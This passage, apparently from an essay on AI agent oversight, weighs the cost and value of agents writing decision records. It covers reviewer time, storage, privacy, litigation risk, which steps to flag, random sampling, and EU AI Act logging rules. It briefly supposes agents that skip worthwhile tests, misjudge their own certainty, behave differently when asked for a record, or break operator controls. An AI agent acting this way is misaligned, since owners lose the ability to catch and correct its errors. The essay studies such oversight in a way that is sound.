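These prices are illustrative, but they would have to be off by a factor of about a thousand for writing to cost more than reviewing. An owner could have the agent write all 10,000 records and people review only 300, for $6,150 a day. The main objection is the delay, because each 100-step task would take 17 minutes longer, mostly to explain steps that take a fraction of a second.

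Records also add to the cost after they are written if they stay in the agent's input, because the model reads them again at every later step. In a 100-step task with one record per step, the model rereads records 4,950 times, for a total of about 5 million tokens. At 30 cents per million for text the model has read before, this adds $1.50 per task, about as much as writing the records did. The software can avoid this charge by moving each record out of the agent's input once the action is over.

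A separate model's estimate is more expensive. At the prices in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, getting estimates for all 10,000 steps would cost $2,300 a day with ordinary reviews or $5,200 with bug searches.

Storing the records costs little. In notes to the Agent Audit Trail, a proposed log format, Sharif estimates that 10,000 entries a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes, or at most 7.2 gigabytes a year. Those entries are mostly hashes. A record with its reasons written out might need 4 kilobytes, or 15 gigabytes a year at the same volume, which costs well under a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. Saving everything the model read, so that a reviewer can re-run the decision, might take a hundred times as much space and cost about $35 a month by the end of the year. According to Sharif, signing an entry takes about 2 milliseconds and getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200.

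### The warning from medicine

Documentation can take up much of a doctor's time when nobody limits it. In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 American physicians, who spent 27% of their office hours face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work.

*National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) analyzed logs of 200,081 US physicians' activity in health record software. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the physicians spent an average of 5.8 hours in the software, including 2.3 hours writing notes. About 2.5 of the 5.8 hours fell outside clinic hours. Infectious disease specialists averaged 8.4 hours in the software. The software stopped counting after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so the true figures may be higher.

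Hospital doctors have a similar burden. *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital* (Verma, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) found that 248 physicians spent 3.8 hours a day using electronic health records, or 37% of their working day. The share was 45% for interns, the most junior doctors. According to *QuickStats* (2021), 91% of office-based physicians in the United States documented care outside normal office hours in 2019, and 8.6% did so for more than four hours a day.

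These studies measured time, not whether the notes improved care. Doctors seem to use the notes. Physicians in Holmgren and colleagues' study spent 1.1 hours reading charts for every 2.3 hours writing notes, and in part of Verma and colleagues' study, reading charts took up 38% of the time clinicians spent on records. But Berdahl found that many notes list examinations that observers didn't see, and Steinkamp found that many repeat text from earlier notes. The time that clinical documentation takes is much better established than the benefit of writing more of it.

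An agent's writing time matters little, so this warning applies mainly to the people who read its records. If five reviewers had to read 10,000 records in an eight-hour day, they would have about 14 seconds for each. That is enough time to check that every field is filled in, but not to notice that the agent left out the best option.

### Private data and lawsuits

A useful reason often contains private information. If an agent approves a late refund because the customer was in the hospital, it must record that so a reviewer can judge the decision. Sharif's draft deals with this by forbidding raw inputs and outputs in the log and storing their hashes instead. If someone uses their right under EU law to have personal data erased, the owner replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's place in the hash chain but not its content.

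Hashes protect privacy less well than they appear to, because anyone who finds the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches, which takes a computer minutes at most. The reviewer also still needs the readable text. Sharif allows owners to keep raw data in a separate, access-restricted system, linked to the log by an entry number. The readable decision record belongs in that system, with a deletion date.

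Lawyers can make a good case both for and against keeping records. Courts in many countries are supposed to judge a decision on what people could reasonably have known at the time, and the best evidence of that is a record from before the action, which the owner can't create later. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists agents' decision traces among the evidence its customers lack, and warns that evidence doesn't exist if nobody collected it before the incident.

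The argument against keeping these records is that opponents in a lawsuit can read them too. In Backof's experiment, jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when the files showed that the auditors had considered alternatives. A large archive will also contain something embarrassing, however careful its owner is. An agent that records 10,000 decisions a day produces 3.65 million records a year. If one in 10,000 contains a sentence that looks terrible after a failure, that is 365 a year. Regulators may see the records as well. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act, the main European law on AI, so that its AI Office can copy a company's records during an inspection and order the company to retain documents. These powers cover only some systems, mainly those that are built on the provider's own general-purpose model or are part of a very large online platform.

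Whether records help or hurt an owner in court depends on how well its agents decide. If half the agents in the migration example skip the test, most failures follow a poor decision, and the record would usually hurt the owner. The record would usually help if only 5% skip it, because most failures would then be bad luck. Even then, the owner would lose some cases it might have won without records, because a record can prove that the agent had identified the risk. Courts have not settled how far an owner counts as knowing what its agent wrote down.

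A company that stores thousands of its agents' warnings and never reads them is probably in the worst position. It has all the exposure that comes with keeping the records, and its agents go on making the same mistakes. An owner has little reason to collect a type of record it doesn't intend to review.

### When a record pays

A record is worth writing when

cost of the record < chance of a review × value of the review

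The value of a review depends on how often the record changes the verdict from wrong to right:

value of the review = chance that the record corrects the verdict × saving from a correct verdict − reviewer's cost

Take the database migration. Skipping a worthwhile test costs $500 on average, and suppose the agent will carry out 20 more such migrations before its owner replaces it. Correcting the mistake then saves $10,000. If one record in ten reveals a mistake that the reviewer would otherwise have missed, a review is worth

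0.1 × $10,000 − $20 = $980

If the owner reviews one migration in ten, the record is worth $98 on average and costs 1.5 cents. It would pay for itself even if the owner reviewed only one migration in 60,000.

Now take an agent that opens a settings file it doesn't need. This wastes a tenth of a cent, so even if the agent would do it another 10,000 times, correcting the habit saves only $10. With the same one-in-ten chance, the value of a review is

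0.1 × $10 − $20 = −$19

An agent shouldn't write a record before reading an ordinary file, because reviewing the record would lose money however little it cost to write. An owner who wants fewer needless reads can count them in the trace. Files that contain passwords or medical details are an exception, because opening one can itself do harm.

Software can review every record at almost no cost, for example by checking whether the agent's choice fits its own probabilities. Because every record is then reviewed without paying a reviewer $20, records become worthwhile for many medium-sized decisions, such as a $50 refund. They still aren't worthwhile for file reads, because preventing a needless one would save only a fifteenth of what the record costs.

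The calculation leaves out any effect that writing the record has on the choice, and the evidence for one is mixed. Aggarwal's models became much more cautious when they first had to consider whether a question was knowable, but the people who used Clearer Thinking's decision tool were no happier with their decisions.

### Which steps to flag

Four conditions make a correct verdict valuable:

- The stakes are high. A review can't save more than the wrong choice would cost.
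- The action is hard to undo. If a tested backup could restore the database for $300, a failure would cost $300 instead of $20,000. A 5% risk of it would come to $15, and nobody would need to examine the choice closely.
- The uncertainty is real, meaning that reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the point where the choice changes. In the complete migration record that point is a 2.2% risk. If every reasonable estimate were 0.01%, or every one were 50%, a reviewer would know the better option without a record.
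- The agent has a choice between live options. If company policy requires a test, the reviewer only has to check in the trace that the agent ran it.

A record is most valuable when all four conditions hold, but the agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether they do. An agent that wrongly believes a migration is 99.9% safe will see no real uncertainty and skip the record that could reveal its error. Agno's decision log has this weakness because it leaves the judgment to the agent.

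Software can detect high stakes and irreversible actions without asking the agent. The owner can list types of action that always need a record, such as deleting data, paying money, changing who has access to a system, or writing to people outside the company. The agent should record these actions even if it reports no doubt and sees only one option. When the agent is unsure about other steps, it can add them to the list, but it shouldn't be able to remove any.

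### Why a random sample is needed too

The owner's list will miss some risky steps, and so will the agent. Suppose that 50 of the 9,800 unflagged steps each day are risky. A daily random sample of 100 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them on one day, and a 92% chance over five days. After 20 days the owner can expect to have found about ten, enough to estimate roughly that the agent and the list miss between 24 and 90 risky steps a day. The owner can then see what the missed steps have in common and extend the list.

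Sampled records also make the evidence about the agent's forecasts more representative, because flagged steps are unusual. The owner can count each sampled record as 98 unflagged steps when estimating how often the agent is overconfident.

A sample can't protect against a single disaster. If one unflagged step a day could destroy the company's data, a daily sample of 100 steps would include that step about once every 98 days. The list of dangerous actions therefore has to err on the side of including too much.

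Asking an agent for a record may also change what it does, in which case the sampled steps no longer represent the others. One solution is to copy the agent's state at a randomly chosen step, let the original continue, and ask the copy for the record. This doesn't delay the original, and the copy answers without knowing the outcome. As with any re-run, though, the copy's reasons may differ from the original's.

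### What the rules require

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs have to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A company could count a decision record as a relevant event, but the article doesn't require reasons, alternatives or probabilities.

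Two other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) covers providers, which supply a system, and *Article 26* (European Commission) covers deployers, which use one. Both apply only to logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in its July amendment. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, either way. An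 agent that migrates an ordinary customer database would usually fall outside these rules.

Guidance from other governments is voluntary. On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, named "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents when it announced the guidance. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organization that followed this advice wouldn't let an agent migrate its customer database, and few of its agents' decisions would need a record.

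*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten practices for American organizations that train or test highly capable agents, including collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. It also tells them to set criteria for near-misses, which it defines as events that caused no incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. A near-miss is often a poor decision that ended well by luck. To recognize one, a reviewer needs to know what was foreseeable beforehand, and a decision record would help with that. However, the definition covers only agents that exceed their instructions and break their operator's controls, so skipping a worthwhile test wouldn't count.

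Sharif's Agent Audit Trail would require more than the AI Act does. It is an individual draft with no official standing, like Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture. The current version, from August 2026, expires on February 19, 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the date for the Act's logging rules, although the EU had already postponed them.

For high-risk systems, the new version also requires a log entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work to another agent. A second entry then records the result. This would require a record before each database migration, but the record would only have to show that the action was authorized.

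| | Events | Reasons | Alternatives | Probability of a named outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Required | No | No | No |
| Agent Audit Trail draft | Required | Optional, as a hash | Optional, as a count | No, only optional confidence and risk scores |

Sharif's example shows how little a reviewer could learn from the optional fields. Before an agent pays £500, its entry gives a confidence of 0.97, a risk score of 0.12 and the number of alternatives considered, which is two. A reviewer can't tell what the alternatives were, whether the risk score is a probability or, if it is, what event it refers to. An owner who wants to use the format could write a full decision record, keep it in the separate restricted system, and put its hash in the field for reasoning. The log would then prove that the full record existed before the payment, without exposing its contents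 to everyone who can read the log.
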